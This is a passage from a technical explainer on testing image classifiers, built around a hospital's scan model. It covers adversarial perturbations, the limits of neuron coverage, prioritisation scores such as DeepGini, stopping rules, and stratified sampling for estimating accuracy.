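L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer f(x) gets further from the label y. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss.

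Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which lie between 0 and 1, by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results and outputs "malignant" if the total is above zero. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction raises the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. A scan with a total of −3 would go from "benign" to "malignant", though a doctor would not see the difference. Projected gradient descent is a stronger version of the attack that starts with a small random change and then takes many such steps, staying within a fixed distance of the original.

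Without a label, the tester can use the model's own answer as y. The attack then searches for violations of the metamorphic relation that an invisible change to the input should not alter the answer.

Pei and colleagues tested whether retraining on the failures they had found would help. They added 100 generated digits to the 60,000 training images, labelling them by a majority vote of the networks. Accuracy improved by one to three percentage points more than when they added the same number of random or adversarial images. Voting avoids labelling by hand, but the retrained model learns any mistake that most of the networks make. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch, the sixth-placed network, on foggy and rainy images. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on new foggy images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on new rainy images. On the original images, it fell only from 0.10 to 0.09.

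Both experiments used test images similar to those added in training or those the network already knew, and repairs may not carry over to other kinds of failure. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found that training on gradient-based attacks did not fix the failures found by a coverage-guided search, or vice versa. The failures remained after retraining even when the search was limited to pixel changes like those of the attacks, so its additional ability to rotate and blur images cannot be the only reason. A tester who has repaired one kind of failure therefore has to search again with a different method.

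### Does neuron coverage help find failures?

Neuron coverage is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. Tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. Code coverage doesn't help with neural networks, because almost any input runs all the code. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs reached 100% code coverage but never more than 34% neuron coverage. They also found that images of two different digits activated fewer neurons in common than two images of the same digit, and concluded that neuron coverage gives a good idea of how many of a network's learned rules the tests have used.

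An example in their own paper casts doubt on this. They imagine a network that mistakes a clown for a car because its neurons for "nose" and "red" are both active, a combination that ordinary tests are unlikely to contain. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so one picture of an ordinary face and another of a red car would cover both neurons without testing a red nose.

Coverage can also be very easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons. The figure depends on how high a neuron's output must be to count as activated, since almost any input can meet a low threshold. Researchers responded with finer measures, such as the DeepGauge criteria, which *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes. One of them,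 k-multisection coverage, divides the range of outputs each neuron produced during training into k equal sections and measures the share of all sections that the tests reach. If a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 and k is 5, tests with outputs of 1.2, 1.8 and 7 reach two of its five sections, or 40%.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examines whether raising neuron coverage makes tests better. The researchers modified two standard attacks by adding a term that rewards spreading activity across more neurons. By varying the term's strength and other settings, they generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks, with more than 200,000 images in total. They then measured how coverage related to three qualities of the tests.

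| Quality of the tests | Strong positive correlations with coverage, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images look | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the network's answers spread over the classes | 3 | 21 |

Testers who aim for high neuron coverage want it to correlate with finding failures, but the correlation was almost never strong. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that these results are correlations, and they do not call neuron coverage useless.

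Yang and colleagues repeated and extended *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020), using four datasets and nine models. Gradient-based attacks found more failures than coverage-guided search. Models retrained on generated images that increased coverage did not differ significantly in quality from models retrained on generated images that did not increase it.

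*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the many failures found by early coverage-guided tools mainly to the adversarial search that accompanied the pursuit of coverage. Pei and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they turned the coverage term on, the number of disagreements on digits fell in all three runs, for example from 871 to 776, while coverage rose by only one or two percentage points. They argued that the remaining disagreements were more diverse, but they measured diversity as the average distance between an altered image and its seed. That distance shows how much the images changed, not how much they differ from one another.

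Work on better criteria continues, with mixed success. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2023 criterion that measures how widely neurons' outputs vary. Adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. To avoid this, the criterion's inventors ignore any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled ImageNet's test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

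Most of this evidence concerns adversarial examples, and Kim and colleagues note that researchers have hardly evaluated coverage on ordinary mistakes. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and Bagherzadeh (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, suspect that coverage does not help with natural inputs either. Kim and colleagues recommend planting known faults in networks and counting how many a set of tests exposes. In a small trial with 101 faulty networks, an ordinary test set exposed 44. The same set exposed 46 after adversarial changes too weak to alter the original network's answers. The difference is too small to rank the two sets, but it contradicts the 2023 study's assumption that the altered set must be worse. Testers have little reason to seek higher coverage until a coverage criterion does well in larger trials of this kind.

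### Generated inputs that have lost their label

Every generator described so far assumes that the altered input has the same correct answer as its seed. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked this assumption with 220 human assessors. They ran five generators on three image tasks and collected images that the tested network had apparently misclassified. Two assessors looked at each image and either chose what it showed or answered that it showed nothing relevant. Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if both assessors gave it one of the task's labels, and discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity.

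| Generator | What it alters | Valid images: digits / house numbers / photographs | Valid images that kept their label: digits / house numbers / photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% / 77% / 90% | 92% / 79% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% / 96% / 100% | 99% / 50% / 95% |
| Sinvad | The code from which an image-generating network draws a picture | 100% / 90% / 60% | 58% / 9% / 83% |
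| Feature Perturbations | The early layers of an image-generating network | 99% / 81% / 100% | 54% / 46% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | A line drawing of the digit | 100% / 61% / not tested | 93% / 9% / not tested |

Images that no longer matched their original labels were a bigger problem than meaningless images. On house numbers, only 38% of valid images kept their original label on average. For example, Sinvad turned a 5 into what people read as a 1. If the network also classified the image as a 1, it was correct, but the generator recorded a failure. Of Sinvad's 100 supposed failures on house numbers, both people judged 67 images valid, and only about six of these were still 5s. For DeepXplore, the corresponding figures were 52 and about 41. The percentages for photographs come from only 20 images per generator, all starting from pictures of pizza, so they are weak evidence about ImageNet as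 a whole.

Automatic validators can reduce the amount of checking. Riccio and Tonella tested two that use a network trained to compress images and then rebuild them. Such a network rebuilds familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, so the validator rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. They rejected most of DeepXplore's digits because the background was no longer black, although people could read them easily. They also accepted all of Sinvad's photographs, including some that people saw as a jumble of parts. An image can also pass as a normal house number while showing a different number from its seed, an error these validators do not check for.

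Checking generated scans requires the hospital to do the labelling work that the search was meant to avoid. A small dark patch might look like dirt to the generator's designer and like a lesion to a radiologist, and no biopsy can show who is right because an artificial scan has no patient. The safest alterations are ones that doctors know to be harmless, such as a slight rotation or a change in brightness that the hospital's own scanners produce. The tester can also use unaltered real scans and rank them by how likely the model is to fail on them.

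### From failure counts to failure rates

Like debug testing of ordinary software, these searches do not show how often a model will fail in use. That depends on the chance of meeting each input:

failure rate = Σ p(x) × fail(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and fail(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. A search finds inputs for which fail(x) is 1, but it does not give their probabilities p(x).

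One of the digit networks in the DeepXplore experiments misread only 1.4% of its ordinary test images, yet the search made it disagree with the other networks 1,968 times from 2,000 seed images. These figures are compatible because the search looked for changes in lighting that would lead to a disagreement, while the error rate was measured on digits as people had written them.

Counts of reported errors can rank models in the wrong order. DeepTest reported 4,854 errors for Rambo, the second-placed network, 1,092 for Chauffeur and 393 for Epoch. Their mean squared errors on the original images were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10 respectively, so the network with the fewest reported errors was the least accurate. One likely reason is that the permitted deviation grows with a network's own error, so Epoch could be further from the human driver's steering angle before an error was counted. Another is that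 4,112 of Rambo's errors came from artificial fog. Rambo may well be worse in fog, but how much that matters depends on the weather where the car will drive.

Suppose fog appears in 1% of a car's images and the network fails on 40% of them, while low sun appears in 20% and the network fails on 5%. A tester who tries 1,000 images of each finds 400 failures in fog and 50 in low sun. On the road, however, fog causes failures on 0.4% of all images and low sun on 1%, so low sun causes two and a half times as many failures as fog. This calculation requires knowing how often each condition occurs and assumes that the 1,000 images are typical of it. If a search had picked the most difficult foggy images, the 40% could not be used as the failure rate for ordinary fog.

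## Ranking unlabelled inputs by how likely they are to fail

The hospital's tester can leave all 10,000 scans unaltered and choose which to label first, which software engineers call prioritisation. The tester runs the model on every scan, computes a score that should be higher when a mistake is more likely, and sorts the scans by score. Specialists diagnose them from the top of the list until the tester decides to stop. Developers can then use the misread scans to repair or retrain the model. Running the model on every scan costs much less than diagnosing even a few hundred of them, so labelling accounts for almost all of the cost.

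### Scores from the model's probabilities

The simplest score is one minus the model's confidence. Another is one minus the margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities, so an input whose top two classes are nearly tied scores high. A third is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which Liem and Panichella used to sort doubtful ImageNet labels.

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed a score of the same name:

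DeepGini = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

DeepGini explains its score with a bag of shapes. If 90% of the shapes are triangles and 10% are circles, and someone draws a shape, puts it back and draws again, the two draws match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the bag is half triangles and half circles, the probability is 0.5. DeepGini treats the model's probabilities as the contents of the bag and calculates the chance that two draws differ. An input with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 1 − (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.185. One with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62, so it ranks higher.

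| Model's probabilities | 1 − confidence | 1 − margin | Entropy (bits) | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.185 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.51 |

All four scores rank the first input as least likely to fail, but they order the other two differently. The margin ranks the input with a near tie between two answers higher, entropy and DeepGini rank the input with the wider spread over three answers higher, and plain confidence gives both the same score.

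Feng and colleagues proved that DeepGini is highest only when every answer has the same probability. They preferred it to entropy because squares are easier to compute than logarithms. The bag is an imperfect analogy, though, because a classifier always gives its most probable answer instead of drawing one at random. If the probabilities in the second row were exactly right, the model's chance of being wrong would be one minus its confidence, or 0.50, rather than DeepGini's 0.62. One minus confidence, the simplest score, therefore has the best justification if the probabilities can be trusted.

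When there are only two possible answers, all four scores rank inputs in the same order. If p is the probability of the chosen answer, DeepGini equals 2p(1 − p), and like the other three scores it falls as p rises from 0.5 to 1. The choice of score therefore would not change the ranking of the hospital's scans, which are either malignant or benign.

### Surprise adequacy

A tester with access to a network's neurons can also check whether an input resembles the training data. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposed two measures of how unfamiliar an input is. Both use the input's activation trace, the list of outputs a chosen set of neurons produces for it.

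Likelihood-based surprise adequacy depends on how common similar traces were in training. The method places a small bell curve around each training trace and averages the heights of all the curves at the new trace. This gives an estimated density f̂(x), and the surprise is

LSA(x) = −log f̂(x)

With natural logarithms, a density of 0.01 gives a surprise of 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. For a classifier, the comparison uses only training inputs that received the same answer as the new input.

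Distance-based surprise adequacy is a ratio of two distances. Suppose the network classifies a new scan as benign. The tester finds the training scan with the closest trace among those the network also calls benign, and records the distance a. Starting from that training scan, the tester then finds the closest one that the network calls malignant, and records the distance b. The surprise is

DSA(x) = a / b

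If b is 8, a new scan at distance 2 has a surprise of 0.25 and one at distance 6 has a surprise of 0.75. The second scan is less typical of benign scans, and the model is more likely to have misclassified it.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo wanted a set of tests with a range of surprise values, not just the most surprising inputs, because an input can be surprising but irrelevant. For example, a picture of a traffic sign would have a very high surprise value for a classifier of animals, but it would be irrelevant to testing it. Later researchers used the same measures to rank inputs.

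The hospital could not compute either measure, because both require the provider's training data, which is proprietary. The provider's testers could, but distance-based surprise is slow. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022), distance-based surprise took more than 17 minutes on average to rank a set of handwritten digits, while DeepGini took about a second.

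### Early experiments

*Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) compared entropy, distance-based surprise and Monte Carlo dropout. In Monte Carlo dropout, the tester runs the network many times on the same input, switching off a different random selection of neurons each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. This also works for networks that output a number instead of a class, such as one in the paper that estimated a taxiing aircraft's position relative to the runway's centre line. The images with the highest uncertainty included some taken near an intersection, where no centre line was visible.

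Byun and colleagues plotted the number of failures found against the number of inputs labelled, then divided the area under this curve by the area under the curve for a perfect ranking. The results ranged from 74.9% to 94.8%. For the digit classifiers, the three methods did about equally well, and all of them worked better on more accurate networks. Entropy scored 94.8% for a network with 95.7% test accuracy and 87.9% for one with 72.9%, even though random ordering would have scored higher on the less accurate network (about 58%, compared with 51%).

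In the same month, Zhang, Sun and colleagues ranked images by how easily a little noise would change the network's answer (*A Noise-Sensitivity-Analysis-Based Test Prioritization Technique for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). They began with two digits. The network gave its top two answers probabilities of 0.81 and 0.18 for the first digit, and 0.95 and 0.03 for the second. They made 50 copies of each digit, inverting a few random pixels in every copy, and the network misread eight copies of the first and five of the second.

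These scores were designed to choose good starting images for adversarial attacks, not to find existing mistakes, but they are closely related to DeepGini. One of them is the variance score Σ(pᵢ − 1/n)², where n is the number of classes. It simplifies to Σpᵢ² − 1/n, so ranking inputs from lowest to highest variance gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest DeepGini.

Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with neuron coverage and surprise coverage, but not with plain confidence. Weiss and Tonella repeated the comparison with more methods, training 100 networks for each task to allow for luck in training. They used the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD, a standard measure of a ranking. If k of the n inputs are failures, and oᵢ is the position of the i-th failure in the ranking, then

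APFD = 1 − (Σ oᵢ)/(kn) + 1/(2n)

If a ranking of ten inputs places the only two failures first and third, its APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. A perfect ranking would score 0.90, and a random one about 0.50.

DeepGini did better than coverage and surprise, but not significantly better than plain confidence. DeepGini and confidence both scored 98.22% on ordinary digits, and they scored 70.89% and 70.81% respectively on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Confidence, margin, entropy and DeepGini all scored 73.52% on film reviews, which the model classified as positive or negative, because the four methods rank inputs identically when there are only two classes. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the four methods on 14 combinations of dataset and network, and their scores never differed by more than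 0.007 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1.

Weiss and Tonella also objected to Feng and colleagues' use of adversarial examples to test rankings. An attack usually makes the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, which leaves the right answer with almost as much probability as the wrong one. DeepGini easily detects such near ties. It scored above 98% in the original experiments with adversarial digits, but 87.8% when Weiss and Tonella mixed ordinary digits with ones damaged in more realistic ways.

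### Confident mistakes

When a model is confidently wrong, any ranking based on its probabilities puts the mistake near the bottom. Suppose 300 of the hospital's 1,520 misread scans show a kind of tumour missing from the provider's data, and the model gives each a 0.99 probability of being benign. Each scan's DeepGini score is 1 − (0.9801 + 0.0001) = 0.0198. A tester who labels the top 200 scans will probably see none of these 300. They may also be the most dangerous mistakes, since a doctor has little reason to question a confident answer.

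Adjusting the confidence scores to be more realistic may not improve the ranking. If the hospital learned that the model was right on only 90% of the scans it scored 0.99, and lowered every score to match, the scans would stay in the same order.

Liu and colleagues instead look for inputs whose predictions changed during training. Developers often save copies of a network, called checkpoints, as they train it. For each input, the method measures how far the probabilities from up to 30 checkpoints differ from the final network's. If the final network gives "benign" a probability of 0.99 and a checkpoint gave it 0.60, the difference is 0.39. The ranking combines the average difference with the final network's margin. It can catch a confident mistake if the network's predictions changed during training, but not a mistake the network made consistently from the start.

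*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between ambiguous inputs, which lie between two classes, and atypical inputs, which lie far from the training data. The method uses the activity of the network's second-to-last layer to estimate how densely the training examples of each class surround an input. Suppose a scan's density is 0.001 for "benign" and 0.00001 for "malignant". The scan isn't ambiguous, because the "benign" density is a hundred times higher, but it could still be atypical if most benign scans have densities near 1. The method combines both measures, so it can rank this scan high for risk of failure even though the network is confident.

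The hospital has neither the checkpoints nor the training data, but it can take the simple precaution of using part of its budget for scans chosen at random. The 300 scans with the unfamiliar tumour are 3% of the total, so 50 random scans have a 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78% chance of including at least one.

### When to stop labelling

Most studies of prioritisation fix the labelling budget in advance. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, work out when another label is no longer worth its cost. Let c be the cost of a label, v the value of finding a failure and F(T) the number of failures found after T labels. The net value of testing is

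V(T) = v × F(T) − c × T

If the next input has a probability p of being a failure, labelling it adds v × p − c on average. This is positive only if p is greater than c/v, so the tester should stop when p falls to the threshold

τ = c / v

If a label costs $1 and finding a failure is worth $20, the threshold is 0.05. The rule assumes that p never rises further down the list. Otherwise, the tester might stop just before a group of failures worth finding.

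The tester doesn't know p, but can estimate it from the last W labels, called a sliding window:

p̂ = (failures among the last W labels) / W

By default, AdaStop ranks inputs by DeepGini and estimates the current failure rate from the 20 most recent labels. An average over all the labels so far would fall too slowly, because it would include the many failures at the top of the list. The default is to stop once the estimate is below 0.05 and the tester has at least 50 labels.

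Shen and colleagues tested AdaStop on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), using four network designs. It found 65–84% of the failures while saving 70–91% of the cost of labelling everything. For one CIFAR-10 network, it found 945 of the 1,196 failures by labelling about 2,348 of the 10,000 images. If each label costs $1 and each failure found is worth $20, the net value is $16,552, compared with $13,920 for labelling every image.

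The estimate is coarse, though. With a window of 20, it can only be a multiple of 0.05, so "below 0.05" means no failures in the last 20 labels. Thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05 are therefore all the same rule, which is why they made AdaStop stop at the same point. Shen and colleagues instead attribute this to sharp drops in the failure rate.

Twenty correct answers in a row can also be luck. Even if 10% of the inputs are still failures, a given run of 20 has a 12% chance of containing none. On the CIFAR-10 network, AdaStop seems to have stopped too soon by its own standard. When Shen and colleagues waited for 50 correct answers in a row, they needed about 940 more labels and found about 130 more failures. About 14% of the extra inputs were failures, almost three times the break-even rate, and the net value rose to $18,272. A tester with similar costs would do better to wait for 50.

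Shen and colleagues found strong downward trends in the failure rate on all three datasets, which supports the assumption of diminishing returns. They warn that the assumption may not hold when failures form several clusters or appear where the model is confident. The hospital's 300 confident mistakes would be such a case, because the failure rate would rise again near the bottom of the list, long after the tester had stopped. The rule also gives every failure the same value, although the provider probably learns less from the fortieth misread scan from one scanner than from the first. Finally, the tester must wait for each result before deciding whether to order the next, which would be slow if every diagnosis took a week.

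### Retraining on the highest-ranked inputs

Testers can also use the labels they collect to improve the model. Feng and colleagues retrained networks after adding the top 10% of adversarial images from each ranking to the training data. Networks retrained with DeepGini's selection averaged 96% accuracy on other adversarial images, compared with 83–85% for those retrained with selections based on coverage. The comparison didn't include randomly chosen images, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would have come from adding any newly labelled images.

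Weiss and Tonella compared ranking with random selection and found that ranking added little. On a mixture of ordinary and damaged digits, retraining with randomly chosen images raised accuracy from 93.68% to 95.52%, about two thirds of the improvement from retraining with DeepGini's choices, which raised it to 96.41%. On ordinary images and reviews, DeepGini's advantage over random selection was at most 0.17 percentage points. Ma (2019), in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, reported much larger benefits from selecting uncertain inputs. On one dataset, this produced up to 80% more improvement than other methods, including random selection. Those experiments also included adversarial images.

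A weak model may learn more from random inputs. Byun and colleagues added 600 images to the training data of four digit-recognition networks. The most accurate network reached 97.95% with images chosen by entropy and 97.48% with random ones, but the least accurate reached 89.93% with entropy and 90.57% with random images. They suggest that a good network benefits from unusual cases while a poor one still needs ordinary examples. They did not repeat the retraining enough times to rule out chance.

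### The accuracy of a ranked sample

A ranking that finds more failures makes the model look less accurate on the labelled inputs. Shen and colleagues' results let readers compare each network's accuracy on the inputs AdaStop selected with its accuracy on the whole set.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy on the labelled inputs | Accuracy on all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64.0% | 91.9% |
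| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 59.8% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ShuffleNetV2 | 60.4% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 53.2% | 85.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 66.2% | 95.5% |
| FashionMNIST, ResNet-20 | 67.3% | 94.3% |

The gap is between 25 and 32 percentage points. It depends on the network, the data and the point at which the tester stopped, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it. The labelled inputs can also put two networks in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, ShuffleNetV2 looks slightly better than ResNet-20 on the labelled inputs, although it is 2.3 points less accurate on the full set.

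Scores that are good for finding failures may not be the best for estimating accuracy. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) examined 17 language models trained to classify program code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Uncertainty scores were effective at finding failures early, but features from the models' internal representations gave more robust estimates of accuracy.

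The hospital's 200 lowest-confidence scans, 90 of which the model misread, reveal almost nothing about its overall accuracy. If the model misread all of the other 9,800 scans, its accuracy would be 1.1%, and if it read them all correctly, 99.1%. Both extremes are implausible, but the 200 labels alone are consistent with any accuracy between them.

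## Estimating accuracy from a small labelled sample

If every scan has a known chance of selection, unlike in a ranked sample, the tester can use 200 labels to estimate both the model's accuracy and the likely error in that estimate. Suppose the provider has delivered an improved model that is right on 9,040 of the hospital's 10,000 scans, or 90.4%, but the tester doesn't know this figure.

### Simple random sampling

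In simple random sampling, every possible set of 200 scans has the same chance of selection. The tester has the selected scans diagnosed and estimates the model's accuracy as the share it got right. If the model is right on 181 of the 200, the estimate is 90.5%. The method is unbiased, meaning that the estimates from all possible samples average exactly 90.4%, the model's true accuracy.

A single estimate can still miss by several points. Score each scan 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. If θ is the true accuracy, the variance of one score is θ(1 − θ), here 0.904 × 0.096 = 0.0868. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, which measures the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

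SE = √(θ(1 − θ)/n) = √(0.0868/200) = 0.021

The typical error is therefore 2.1 percentage points. This formula assumes the tester can draw the same scan twice. Without repeats, the variance is multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1), where N is the number of scans. Here that factor is 0.98, so it hardly changes the error.

The tester doesn't know θ, so uses the estimate of 0.905 instead. In large samples the estimates follow a bell curve, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of θ. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 90.5% plus or minus 4.1 points, or 86.4% to 94.6%.

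The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels. To get within one point either way, the hospital would need about 2,500 diagnoses, a quarter of all its scans. Li and colleagues warn against the common belief that 30 examples make a large sample. With 30 labels, the interval here would extend more than ten points in each direction.

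The interval is also unreliable when failures are very rare. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, repeatedly drew small random samples of handwritten digits to test a network that was 99.05% accurate. In 18 of 30 repetitions, the sample contained no failures. The estimated accuracy was then 100% and the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval wrongly implies that the network never fails.

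### Dividing the scans into strata

Before labelling any scans, the tester knows how confident the model is about each one. In stratified sampling, the tester uses this knowledge to divide the inputs into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, a 2016 paper on using strata to estimate a classifier's accuracy, cites two earlier works in which stratified sampling generally gave more precise estimates than simple random sampling for the same number of labels.

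Li and colleagues used three strata: the 80% of inputs with the highest confidence, the next 10% and the lowest 10%. The hospital's strata would contain 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 scans. Suppose the model is right on 98%, 75% and 45% of the scans in these strata. Its overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.904, as before.

To estimate that figure, the tester finds the accuracy in each stratum's sample and weights it by the stratum's share of all scans. If Wⱼ is the share of stratum j, aⱼ its true accuracy, âⱼ the accuracy in its sample and nⱼ the number of labels it receives, then

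estimate = Σ Wⱼ âⱼ

variance = Σ Wⱼ² aⱼ(1 − aⱼ)/nⱼ

The simplest way to divide the labels is proportional allocation, which gives each stratum the same share of the labels as it has of the scans, here 160, 20 and 20. The standard error falls from 2.1 points to 1.7. If the model is right on 157, 15 and 9 of the scans in the three samples, the total is again 181 and the estimate is again 90.5%, but the interval narrows from plus or minus 4.1 points to plus or minus 3.3.

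Li and colleagues explain the improvement with the law of total variance. Let H be the score of a scan drawn at random, and Z anything the tester can observe about it without a label, such as its stratum. Then

Var(H) = E[Var(H | Z)] + Var(E[H | Z])

The first term is the average variance of the scores within a stratum, and the second is the variance in accuracy between strata. In the example, the total of 0.0868 is 0.0592 within strata plus 0.0276 between them. A random sample can contain too many or too few low-confidence scans by chance, and the second term measures the error this causes. Proportional allocation fixes the mix in advance, so only the first term remains, and √(0.0592/200) gives the 1.7 points. A simple random sample would need about 293 labels for the same precision.

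Li and colleagues call this technique conditioning. It requires a Z that is closely related to whether the model is right, and a sample that represents every value of Z. These requirements conflict, because a Z that predicts failures precisely will usually have many values, and a small sample can't cover them all. Li and colleagues see the same two ideas in ordinary code coverage, where testers assume that inputs that run the same part of a program will succeed or fail together, and then try to run every part.

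Stratifying reduces the variance of the estimate very little when accuracy differs only moderately between strata. The hospital's earlier model was right on 96% of scans from one make of scanner and 80% from the other. Using the two makes as strata would reduce the variance by only 4%, because most of the uncertainty is about which scans the model misreads from the second make. The tester may still want these strata to report accuracy separately for each make.

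### How many labels each stratum should get

With proportional allocation, the bottom stratum has 20 labels and the top one has 160. An extra label in the bottom stratum would reduce the variance of the estimate about 12 times as much as one in the top stratum, because the model gets a mix of right and wrong answers on the least confident scans but is nearly always right on the most confident ones.

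In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the division of labels that makes the variance as small as possible. Neyman allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its scores:

nⱼ ∝ Wⱼ √(aⱼ(1 − aⱼ))

The products for the three strata are 0.112, 0.043 and 0.050, so 200 labels divide into about 109, 42 and 49. The standard error is 1.45 points. A simple random sample would need more than 400 labels to match that.

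Li and colleagues shifted even more of the labels to low-confidence scans. After pilot experiments, they gave 20% of the labels to the highest-confidence stratum and 40% to each of the other two.

| Stratum | Scans | True accuracy | Labels, proportional | Labels, Neyman | Labels, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 8,000 | 98% | 160 | 109 | 40 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 75% | 20 | 42 | 80 |
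| Lowest confidence | 1,000 | 45% | 20 | 49 | 80 |
| Standard error of the estimate | | | 1.7 points | 1.45 points | 1.9 points |

The 40/80/80 division is only slightly better than random sampling here, because the estimate for 8,000 scans depends on 40 labels. It does much better when the model makes almost no mistakes in the top stratum. If the model were right on 99.9% of those scans instead of 98%, the variance would be about a fifth of random sampling's.

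The weights are essential whenever the labels are not allocated proportionally. With the 40/80/80 division, the model would be right on about 39 + 60 + 36 = 135 of the 200 labelled scans. A tester who forgot the weights would report an accuracy of 67.6%, almost 23 points too low. Comparisons between selection methods have the same problem. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the estimated accuracy as the accuracy on the selected inputs. This puts any method that deliberately selects failures at a disadvantage unless something corrects for the selection.

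Neyman allocation depends on the accuracy in each stratum, which is what the tester is trying to estimate. The tester can label a small pilot sample first, but a small pilot can be badly misleading. If the pilot has two scans from each stratum, the model has a 96% chance of being right on both scans from the top stratum, in which case the scores there will seem not to vary. A rule that always puts the next label where it appears to help most would stop sampling that stratum, which holds 80% of the hospital's scans, and treat the model as perfect on it.

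Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, propose a rule that allows for this uncertainty. Before each new label, the rule randomly draws a plausible variance for each stratum, from a range that is wide while the stratum has few labels. It then puts the label where those variances imply the largest improvement. They tested the rule on a classifier of online comments, using five equal-sized confidence strata and 2,000 labels. The ideal division, calculated from the true variances, gave 703 labels to the least confident stratum. Their rule gave it 695, while the rule that relied on the pilot gave it 1,506. The mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true figure) was 8% higher than the ideal division's for their rule and almost 34 times the ideal division's for the other.

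In the same experiment, giving every stratum the same number of labels led to a mean squared error only 21% above the ideal. Because the strata were equally large, this was also proportional allocation. Avoiding a bad division therefore matters much more to the tester than finding the perfect one. Like AdaStop, Morikawa and colleagues' method has to wait for each result before the next step.

Another way to avoid a pilot is to predict the variances from the model's confidence scores. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tried this with an image classifier on many datasets. Neyman allocation based on the raw scores was sometimes worse than simple random sampling. It became reliable when they used a stronger model's scores and adjusted them to match observed accuracy, but the adjustment used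 labels for half of each dataset, which is more than the hospital can collect. Proportional allocation is safer because, when the strata are large, its variance is never higher than that of simple random sampling, however poorly the strata are chosen. Fogliato and colleagues recommend it as the default, although the gain ranged from nothing on some datasets to about a tenfold reduction in variance on others.

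Dividing the labels among groups to best estimate the overall average may leave a small group of patients with hardly any. Morikawa and colleagues advise setting a minimum number of labels for each group that matters for safety or fairness.

### When confidence scores mislead

If the model doesn't suit local patients, its confidence scores may be wrong too. Suppose accuracy in the three strata is actually 80%, 60% and 40%, which gives 74% overall. Simple random sampling then has a standard error of 3.1 points. The 40/80/80 division raises this to 5.1 points, which makes the variance 2.7 times as large. Proportional allocation is still slightly better than simple random sampling, at 3.0 points.

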